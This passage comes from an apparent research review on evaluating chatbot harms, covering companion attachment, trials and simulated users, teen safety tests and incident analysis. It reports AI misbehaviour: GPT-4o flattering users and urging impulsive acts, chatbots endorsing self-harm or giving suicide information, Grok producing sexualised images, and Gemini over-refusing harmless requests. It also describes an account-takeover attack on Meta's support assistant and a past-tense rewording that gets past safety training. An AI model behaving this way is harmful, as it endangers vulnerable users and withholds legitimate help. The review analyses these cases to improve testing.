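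The size of the reaction is less certain. The working paper's daily counts imply that the share of negative posts rose from about 25 to 38 percent, a smaller jump than in the later study, so the result depends on how researchers select and label posts. The number of posts roughly quadrupled, from 93 to 374 a day, so some of the increase in negativity may have come from unhappy people who had rarely posted before, rather than from a change in how regular posters felt. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are not typical and that the team measured language but did not assess anyone clinically.

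His team supplemented the posts with surveys. In the working paper, 101 Replika users rated themselves as closer to the chatbot than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. Another 120 expected to mourn the loss of their Replika more than that of a favourite car or app, but less than that of a pet. Replika's chief executive helped to post the second survey on the company's official channels, where devoted customers gather. According to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), the final study included seven surveys with 1,452 participants. The same paper describes a preprint by Do and colleagues, which found that language about anxiety, grief and suicide increased in online communities after 30 disruptions to companion chatbots across several platforms.

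Attachment may not be the only reason for the protests. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of posts that demanded the return of GPT-4o. Only about 27 percent of the posts contained signs of attachment to the model. The study identified the decisive trigger as users' loss of the ability to choose the model they preferred. Replika seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In March 2023, it let people who had joined before February of that year restore the old version of their companion.

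These updates show that a change can improve a chatbot's replies and still distress its users, which scoring the replies alone would not reveal. GPT-5 was an improvement by the usual tests because it was less inclined to flatter people and agree with them, but some users experienced that change as a bereavement. De Freitas advises companies to avoid updates that alter a chatbot's warmth, but to follow that advice OpenAI would have had to keep the manner that worried its critics. A developer could reduce the conflict by measuring attachment before an update and giving attached users notice, or by not encouraging the attachment in the first place.

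### The evidence that chatbots help

De Freitas and colleagues also review research in which Replika users reported less loneliness, greater wellbeing and fewer suicidal thoughts. Most of these studies rely on self-reports, but one, from De Freitas's own group, found causal evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness. De Freitas does not consider attachment to a chatbot a problem in itself, because it can give people a sense of security. In the ChatGPT survey, both ordinary and heavy users said that it helped them cope with difficult situations. Anthropic describes the vast majority of personal conversations with Claude as productive, such as those in which people thought through their options and then made their own decisions.

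Benefits and harms can also occur in the same users. Scientific American describes an analysis of posts by people who used the chatbot Replika before modern language models existed. Many praised it for making them feel less alone, and some preferred it to their friends because it listened without judging. One user asked whether they should cut themselves with a razor, and the chatbot said they should.

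A Finnish-led study followed Replika users' Reddit posts over two years and interviewed 18 people who used AI companions. In Aalto University's announcement, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researchers say the support is real but suggest that it makes human relationships seem more demanding by comparison, so people gradually stop reaching out. The Helsinki research institute HIIT, which published the same announcement, adds that Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups.

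The Finnish researchers' explanation is plausible, but their interviews suggest another. Participants often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship. Such people might have grown more distressed over the following months even without a chatbot, and some might have fared worse without one. The comparison groups can account for this only if their members were struggling as much at the start, which is hard to establish from Reddit posts.

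The short-term relief and the long-term decline could both be real. To test this, researchers would have to randomly offer lonely people either a companion chatbot or some other source of company, such as a weekly phone call, and follow both groups for a year or more. They would also need enough participants to include the small minority who become heavy users. If one person in 50 became a heavy user, a trial the size of Fang and colleagues' would include about 20 of them, split between the groups.

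## Can laboratory studies and simulated users predict harm in deployment?

Before release, a developer has no ordinary users to study, so it can recruit volunteers or have language models or its own staff simulate users. Emotional reliance is hard to assess with either method because it develops slowly and its serious forms affect few people.

### Five differences from ordinary use

Studies of chatbots tend to have limited ecological validity because they differ from ordinary use in who the users are, how long and why they use the chatbot, what they have at stake, and what memory or account history the chatbot can draw on.

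Volunteers are usually adults with the time and patience to finish a study. Researchers rarely enrol children or people in crisis, for good reason, although these are the users people worry about most. Many studies are also short. In their paper on interaction harms, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the platforms researchers use for such experiments mainly support single sessions.

Purpose and stakes can change how people behave. In the Oxford medical trial, researchers told participants to ask about symptoms they did not have. Someone with a real headache has more reason to keep asking questions but may be too frightened to describe the pain well, so it's unclear whether real patients would do better or worse.

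Account history matters because a chatbot and its safety features may use earlier conversations, and a tester who opens a new account has none.

Differences between study conditions and deployment matter only if they change the result. Researchers can find out in one session whether people notice a warning label, but not whether they will become attached to a chatbot over several months.

### Why a trial can miss a rare harm

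Suppose that 0.15 percent of a chatbot's users show some serious warning sign, the rate OpenAI estimated for emotional attachment in a given week. A trial of 981 people, the number who completed Fang and colleagues' study, would include about 1.5 cases on average (981 × 0.0015). There is about a 23 percent chance (0.9985⁹⁸¹) that it would include none.

Finding no cases among 981 people would therefore be weak reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. For a product with 800 million weekly users, that would be about 2.4 million people.

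Comparing two versions of a chatbot takes many more people. Suppose a new voice doubles the rate from 0.15 to 0.30 percent. The standard formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.0015 and 0.0030. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real doubling. The trial would need about 15,600 people per group, and even then the researchers would be comparing only about 23 cases with 47.

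Researchers could recruit people at higher risk instead. If 3 percent of them would show the sign without using the product, detecting a doubling to 6 percent takes about 745 people per group. But this would mean giving vulnerable people a product that the researchers suspect is harmful, and an ethics board might well refuse to approve the study.

Smaller trials can still detect average changes, such as a general rise in attachment. They can also identify mechanisms, because researchers can change one feature of the chatbot and observe the effect.

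### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in two trials run by the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of the model Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions' replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and expressions of personal interest in the user.

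The researchers controlled the warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations as it processed text. Multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller number made the model more or less "relationship-seeking". The steered model hardly changed when the researchers tested it with requests to behave differently, whereas participants could have used such requests to undo a written instruction that set the tone.

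The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the population by age, gender and race. Participants talked to their version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91 percent stayed to the end. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

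| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions, compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics, compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
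| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.06 |

All rows except the last use scales from 0 to 100. The warmer versions made people feel more understood and more inclined to seek AI companionship, but did not improve their average emotional health.

A one-session study would have missed how participants' responses changed over time. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Participants also grew sadder each week about their conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of this increase came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily task. Losing the pay could explain some of the increase in every group, but not why sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking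 versions.

Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and placed the median 2025 model slightly below the moderately warm version. Testing only the two extremes would have missed both the peak in attachment and the level of warmth typical of 2025 models.

The chatbot's memory had little effect, although participants clearly noticed it. This is some evidence that a study of a chatbot without memory can still be informative, but four weeks of short chats give a chatbot far less to remember than a year of daily use.

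The trial was large enough to rule out that the warmer versions changed average emotional health by more than about 0.05 standard deviations. It could still have missed serious harm to a few people. If a version lowered the emotional health of one person in a hundred by two standard deviations and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at the end of each week rose or fell over the month. For 23 percent, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. But even if the two changes were unrelated, 28 percent would show this pattern, because sadness rose for 68 percent of participants and liking fell for 41 percent.

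Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and for every 11 when they also discussed emotional topics. But these are changes in questionnaire answers, and the trial did not establish that anyone had a clinical problem.

Participants could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation, and used it only for technical issues. But someone who is growing attached to a chatbot has little reason to press a button that ends the session. And if serious cases occur at a rate of 0.15 percent, the main trial would have included only about three.

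### How closely simulated users resemble people

Simulated users could solve the problem of small samples, since a developer can run 15,600 conversations without recruiting anyone. The results are useful only if the simulated users behave like real ones. In October 2025, *SimulatorArena* (2025) reported that no benchmark had yet systematically tested whether they were good substitutes for people. Researchers have since made several direct comparisons.

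*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models as they played customers in the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. An AI agent played the customer service assistant each time. The study scored each model from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures of how closely it matched people. Four measures cover behaviour, one covers how often the agent succeeded, and one covers the ratings customers gave afterwards.

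The score for each behaviour is twice the smaller of the two rates, divided by their sum and multiplied by 100. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

The simulated users made the agent's job too easy. They tended to supply all the details at once and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. A developer who relied on the higher figure would underestimate how often real customers leave without the help they need.

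The obvious remedies did not work well. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people scored below the best general-purpose models. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some behaviours improved but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

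The human participants in this comparison were only pretending to be customers, so the score measures how closely a model resembles a paid volunteer acting as a traveller. That volunteer may be much calmer than someone about to miss a family funeral. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend to open-ended social conversation, where emotional reliance is most likely to develop.

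Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, avoided the role-playing problem by starting from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Huang picked out points where the chatbot had challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. A language model then wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared it with the real user's reply.

| Share of next messages that disputed the chatbot's reply | Real users | One GPT-based simulator |
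|---|---|---|
| Chatbot challenged the user | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Chatbot endorsed the user's view | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| Chatbot endorsed the user's view and was right | 7% | 16% |
| Chatbot endorsed the user's view and was wrong | 12% | 58% |

Real users objected mainly when the chatbot disagreed with them, whereas this simulator objected mainly when the chatbot was wrong, even if the chatbot was agreeing with it. In a test for delusions, this difference could hide the problem. A person will probably carry on after the chatbot agrees with their false belief, but this simulator would often argue, interrupting the spiral the test is meant to detect.

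Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude did better, reacting to being challenged or endorsed much as real users did. Huang concludes that researchers should measure this for each simulator they use. But most WildChat users were presumably not delusional, so a simulator could pass Huang's check and still imitate a delusional user poorly.

A simulated user can also seem convincing without being accurate. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model rated dialogues with simulated users above human reference dialogues (0.851 against 0.772), partly because the simulated dialogues were longer and more cooperative, which raised their scores. The two sets scored almost equally on clarity and awareness of context, which depend less on length. Someone testing a chatbot for the public may need users who are unclear and give up early.

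### Checking a simulated test against people

Researchers can make simulated tests more trustworthy by checking the tests' predictions about people. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* for AnthroBench, a test of 14 humanlike behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or a body. A simulated user had 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots, and three language models labelled most of the behaviours. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the conversations that included the behaviour did not show it until after the chatbot's first reply.

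The researchers then randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. People rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. They were also more likely to describe the first in words normally used for people.

This check supports the claim that the behaviours in the test make a chatbot seem human. It doesn't show that the test can tell ordinary products apart, since the two versions were deliberately made very different and the four chatbots had similar results. It also measured only how people perceived the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues' trial went beyond perception and found that warm versions, which used many of the same behaviours, increased attachment. But it found no effect on average wellbeing within a month, so a high AnthroBench score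 is not yet evidence of harm.

Tests for delusion and dependence need a similar check. According to Digital Trends, researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce also found an improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's own tests showed improvement too. Agreement among several groups makes it less likely that the improvement is a quirk of one test. To learn whether users benefit, researchers could give volunteers a harmless false idea, let them discuss it with an old or a new model, and compare how firmly the two groups believe it afterwards.

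### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

Account history became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026. In August, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that ChatGPT turns on for users aged 13 to 17. If a parent links an account to the teenager's, OpenAI can alert the parent to conversations that suggest a serious risk, such as suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. OpenAI employees review flagged content first, and the company aims to alert parents within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

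Testers for the non-profit Common Sense Media posed as teenagers and sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The non-profit's assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

To test the alerts, testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each one to a parent account. They played four invented teenagers, including a 14-year-old who asks for help planning her suicide. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none triggered an alert.

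Testing on older accounts produced four alerts. Two came from an account on which testers ran 990 prompts over several weeks before the launch. These alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch from an account with 450 prompts, each within an hour of testing on that topic. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of troubling conversations, not on how serious a single conversation is.

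OpenAI disputes this, saying in a statement quoted in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. It had told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before parents can receive alerts, and then added this to its help pages. Engadget reports that OpenAI also suspects a technical issue delayed some messages.

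Common Sense Media checked its records and found that it had linked some of the new accounts for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion. Before testing, it had confirmed with OpenAI that the teen features had fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. That confirmation does not establish that alerts were working on each new account.

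OpenAI's explanation fits the accounts linked for less than three hours, but not the accounts linked for longer, unless a technical fault affected them too. Even if the explanation is entirely right, a parent who links accounts after a worrying conversation at dinner might get no alert that evening.

Common Sense Media's explanation is also uncertain. The new accounts were on the free plan, while the older accounts that produced alerts were on a paid one, so the plan could have made a difference, and chance could have played a part too. The two older accounts produced four alerts from 792 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource, or about one in 200. If the new accounts sent 280 such prompts in total, and each independently had the same chance of triggering an alert, the chance of getting no alerts would be 24 percent. The real chance per prompt may be higher, because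 the system may avoid repeating alerts on the same topic.

The three-hour delay doesn't obviously affect the assessment's other results. For 201 prompts that the psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33 percent before the launch to 23 percent after it. The share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused these changes. Since no teenagers took part, these are capability results about a finished product, and they can't show whether distressed teenagers are more likely to call a hotline or talk to a trusted adult.

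Account history may also have affected the test of age detection. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age but never switched to the teen version. OpenAI's system also uses how long an account has existed and how its owner uses it, and a week of staged conversations provides little of this information. Still, a child who lies about their age when signing up would also start with a new account, so the test was realistic in this respect.

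A better test of the alerts would separate the possible causes. Testers could open a larger set of accounts on the same plan and send the same messages from all of them, from some an hour after linking and from others a day after. Some accounts would have no history, some weeks of homework questions, and some weeks of troubling conversations. If OpenAI is right, the accounts linked for a day should produce alerts whatever their history, but if Common Sense Media is right, only those with troubling histories should. The homework accounts matter most, because they resemble the account of a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months and mentions suicide for the first time.

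## Which known incidents could each layer have caught?

Researchers can use trials and simulations to look for harm before release. They can also start from a harm that has already happened and ask what kind of evaluation would have revealed the problem in time. Several public databases collect such incidents. Editors review the reports submitted to the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, while the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that groups news stories automatically.

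### Two counts that disagree

Two studies have sorted incidents by the DeepMind layers. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, read reports of 499 generative AI incidents from the first two databases. They identified 14 "failure modes", or ways things went wrong, and assigned groups of them to the three layers. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used language models to label incidents from all three databases with the first layer at which harm arose. They give results by layer for 1,894 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

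| Layer | Li and colleagues: failures in 499 incidents | Allmendinger and colleagues: incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 118 | 1,107 (58%) |
| Human interaction | 310 | 472 (25%) |
| Systemic | 112 | 315 (17%) |

The first column adds up to more than 499 because one incident can involve several failures. The largest layer is human interaction in one study and capability in the other.

Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of incidents. Malicious use, such as making a deepfake to defraud someone, appears in 198 of the incidents that Li and colleagues read. Allmendinger and colleagues included an incident only if they could link it to a company that files with the SEC, and often nobody knows whose tool a fraudster used. Misuse by malicious actors makes up 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents they collected but only 8 percent of those they could match to company filings. Their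 sample also covers older kinds of AI, including Tesla's driver assistance, and leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. The capability layer's share of all recorded incidents is therefore probably lower than 58 percent.

The counts also depend on where each layer begins. Li and colleagues put poor training data at the systemic layer, whereas Weidinger and colleagues treat inspection of training data as capability evaluation. Even if every systemic failure in the first column moved to the capability layer, the capability total would be at most 230, well below the total for human interaction. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes similar inconsistencies across the field in how organisations define, categorise and report incidents.

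Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label every incident and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, relabel a tenth of them. Their agreement on the layer, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73 to 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two models from one developer may make the same mistakes, so a comparison with a person is more informative. A human coder and the larger model reached 0.92 on 100 incidents, but that figure covers all the labels together.

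Li and colleagues labelled the incidents by hand. Two of them worked separately, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed. If a report didn't establish whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed someone had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they treated this as the wrong decision.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that sorts reports from the AI Incident Database by five schemes, including severity and cause, but none corresponds to the three layers. Experts can also disagree about what happened, even when they read the same reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, measured with a version of kappa that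 gives partial credit for close ratings.

MIT classifies only 2 percent of incidents as "pre-deployment". The label refers to when the harm arose, but a fault that first hurts someone after release may have been detectable in testing months earlier.

A test at one layer can also catch a harm that arises at another. In April 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. Allmendinger and colleagues place this incident at the human interaction layer, because the attackers exploited the chatbot by talking to it. But a capability test could have revealed the weakness before launch, because a tester with a dummy account could have typed the same messages.

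### Four questions about each incident

Neither study asks which test could have caught an incident, so the verdicts below are new judgements on individual cases. They rest on four questions:

1. Could an evaluator have seen the behaviour in the system's outputs alone, only by studying real users, or only across many users at once?
2. Did a suitable test exist at the time?
3. Did the developer run it?
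4. Did anyone act on what they found?

Each case goes to the innermost layer at which a warning was possible, since testing there usually takes the fewest resources. Some harms involve failures at two layers. For example, lawyers have submitted court documents containing information that a chatbot made up. Li and colleagues consider both the false output and the lawyer's failure to check it necessary for the harm, so avoiding either one would have prevented it.

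A test counts as suitable only if evaluators could have chosen it without knowing what would go wrong, because almost any failure looks testable once someone has published the exact words that triggered it.

Some behaviour is visible in outputs but too rare for a test to find. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. If a model produced such a reply once in every 10 million, a test of 100,000 typical prompts would have about a 1 percent chance of finding one. Testers would need prompts that made the failure more likely, and they might not know which prompts would do that.

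### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem came from how OpenAI trains its models to give better replies. The model replies to sample requests, and the company scores the replies using several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

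Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before release, the update went through four kinds of check:

- **Offline evaluations**, which used fixed sets of questions to test mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, generally looked good.
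- **Safety evaluations** looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy.

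No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's guidelines discouraged it. Researchers at Anthropic had published suitable tests by 2023. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

OpenAI had good test results, but a few experts felt vaguely uneasy about the update. The company released it because users had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later called the release "the wrong call" and changed its rules for approving updates.

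Sycophancy is visible in a model's replies, so this was a failure at the capability layer. Without recruiting volunteers, a tester could have described a foolish plan to the old and new versions and checked whether the new one praised it more.

The A/B test did involve real users, but its results wrongly favored the update. OpenAI judged the new version partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, after using the same kind of rating to train it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophantic models may exploit quirks in the people who rate them, so that their answers look better without being better. A larger A/B test would have measured the update's popularity more precisely, but not whether people later regretted following the model's advice.

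The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its expert testers (Willison, 2025). The criticism is reasonable, but its strength depends on how often the testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI's account does not include that information.

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update fairly easily because it had been in use for only a few days. When the company replaced GPT-4o altogether that August, some users grieved for the model.

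### Deaths and lawsuits

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. In their complaint, they allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards.

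In November 2025, families and users filed seven more lawsuits over GPT-4o. Four concerned suicides, and the others alleged delusions or other psychological harm. All of these claims are allegations.

Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophancy update, so the update can't explain his death. If the complaint is accurate, the model already behaved dangerously in a version that OpenAI considered balanced enough to restore.

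OpenAI was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide. But on the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. The tests were therefore probably too short. Evaluators could have used a simulated user to continue a conversation for a hundred turns, as OpenAI now does, and checked how the replies changed. This would have been a capability test, and the technology for it was available in 2024.

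Such a test could have exposed unsafe replies, but finding out whether they contributed to anyone's death requires evaluation at the human interaction layer.

The alleged 377 flags also belong to that layer, since they came from monitoring a real user. If the allegation is true, OpenAI had a warning and failed to act on it, so more testing was not the only remedy. But acting on every flag would be difficult, because at the rate OpenAI published later that year, about 1.2 million people a week show possible signs of suicidal planning in their conversations. The company would need a way to decide whom to help first, and how.

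### Two failures of image generation

In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after users shared images of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

A tester could have found the first problem by asking for pictures of a few well-known historical groups. A conventional bias test might have hidden it, because if evaluators had asked for pictures of nurses or doctors and rewarded variety, the tuning would have improved the score. Evaluators also needed to include prompts where history limits who should appear in the picture. Google explained what had gone wrong with the system but didn't say which tests it had run.

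Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's images that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited the tool to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

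Under Allmendinger and colleagues' coding rules, this harm arises at the human interaction layer, because people used a working system to harm others. But a tester with a photograph of a consenting adult could have found within minutes that Grok would comply. There had also been an outside warning the previous August, when a journalist reported that a video tool from xAI, Grok's developer, produced topless clips of a celebrity.

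The capability test would have been enough to justify blocking these requests, since undressing people without their consent is unacceptable in any context. It could not have predicted that there would be 3 million images, because that number depended on how easily people could make a request on X and how many copied what they saw others do. An evaluator would have had to study the product and its audience to foresee the scale.

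### A harm that no single output reveals

In each of these cases, an evaluator could have recognised at least part of the problem by reading a conversation or looking at a picture. Allmendinger and colleagues' collection also includes a different kind of incident. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, which threatened the outlets' income and, with it, press freedom.

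Each page of search results could have looked reasonable. The harm shows up only in each outlet's total visits from a very large number of searches. Google could have looked for it by applying the ranking changes to a small share of searches and comparing the traffic to different kinds of outlet. Search ranking is not generative AI, but a chatbot that summarises the news could take readers from publishers in the same way.

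The table applies the four questions to all six cases. "Unclear" means that the accounts described here do not settle the question.

| Case | Innermost layer that could give a warning | Suitable test at the time | Did the developer run it? | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Capability | Yes: published tests for sycophancy | No | OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts, then withdrew the update |
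| Deaths linked to GPT-4o (alleged) | Capability for unsafe replies, human interaction for their effects | Yes for replies: long simulated conversations | Unclear for long conversations | The Raines allege that nobody acted on flagged messages |
| Gemini's pictures of people, 2024 | Capability | Yes: requests for historical groups | Unclear | Google paused the feature after complaints |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Capability | Yes: requests to alter a test photograph | Unclear | X restricted the tool after the images had spread |
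| Meta's support assistant, 2026 | Capability, if testers include its account tools | Yes: adversarial testing | Unclear | Unclear |
| Turkish news outlets, 2024 | Systemic | Yes: staged release with traffic counts | Unclear | Unclear |

In five of the six cases, a better test of the system's outputs could have given a warning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that testing before release cannot anticipate every failure, such as when a harmful request reworded in the past tense gets around a model's safety training. However, sycophancy, unsafe replies about suicide and sexualised images of real people were all familiar risks that developers could have tested for.

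Adding studies of users and society would therefore be a poor substitute for fixing obvious gaps in model tests. Context may still decide whether a capability causes harm, since it determined how many people saw Grok's images and how ChatGPT's replies affected someone in distress.

The layers fit some recent incidents badly because the tests themselves caused or risked the harm. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) covers 22 incidents with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Only one of these incidents took place in deployment, and three involved training or evaluation environments that reached public services.

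### Hindsight and missing incidents

People who know an incident happened tend to overrate the warnings that came before it. Suppose a company makes 100 updates, two of which turn out badly, and its expert testers have doubts about 20, including both bad ones. To someone reviewing only the two failures, the testers seem to have been right every time. But if the company had stopped every update they doubted, it would have stopped 18 good ones as well. That might be acceptable when a delay does little harm, but judging it requires studying the good updates as well as the failures.

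A fairer test would include releases that went well. Researchers could give evaluators the information available before each of several releases, without revealing the outcome, and ask which tests they would run and which releases they would stop. Comparing their answers with what happened would show how often they raised false alarms. The answers would also show whether evaluators agree with each other, which nobody has checked for the verdicts in the table. MIT's experts had trouble agreeing even on how severe a harm was.

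The choice of cases matters too. Failures that are visible in a single output are the most likely to become famous, because people can share a strange picture or an alarming reply as a screenshot. This helps explain why a capability test could have caught most of the famous cases.

Databases have a similar bias. Li and colleagues point out that both of their sources define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking, seldom appear. Sensational subjects such as deepfakes may be over-reported, while companies have little reason to publicise faults they find during development. The systemic layer's small share in both counts is therefore only weak evidence that systemic harm is rare.

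Some recorded incidents are test results. One entry in Allmendinger and colleagues' collection is a 2020 study that ran a capability test on five speech recognition systems and found that they got 35 percent of words wrong on average for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Counting such cases as evidence that capability tests catch harm is partly circular, because there would have been no entry without the test.

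How an incident comes to light can also create misleading patterns. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, finds that the type of disclosure accounts for much of the apparent pattern in outcomes and agent autonomy across its 336 main cases. The registry can still help evaluators find gaps in their tests. Comparing its cases with the InjecAgent test showed that attack-only tests miss failures that involve no attacker. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since its authors work for a company that sells security products for agents.

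Companies reported only 33 (1.7 percent) of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to SEC filings. They were also less likely to have warned investors about harms further from the model. Their filings did not mention the type of risk involved, either before or after the incident, in 44 percent of cases at the capability layer, 58 percent at the human interaction layer and 60 percent at the systemic layer. These filings exist to inform investors, so a company may have considered a risk that it left out.

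Developers usually keep the tests they ran before an incident private, even when the incident itself becomes public. OpenAI's account of the sycophancy update is unusual because it describes both the test results that looked good and the doubts the company dismissed. In most of the other cases, outsiders can't tell whether the developer never ran the right test or ran it and released the system anyway. They therefore can't tell whether the developer needed better tests or someone with the power to stop the release.

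## Can society-wide effects be estimated before release?

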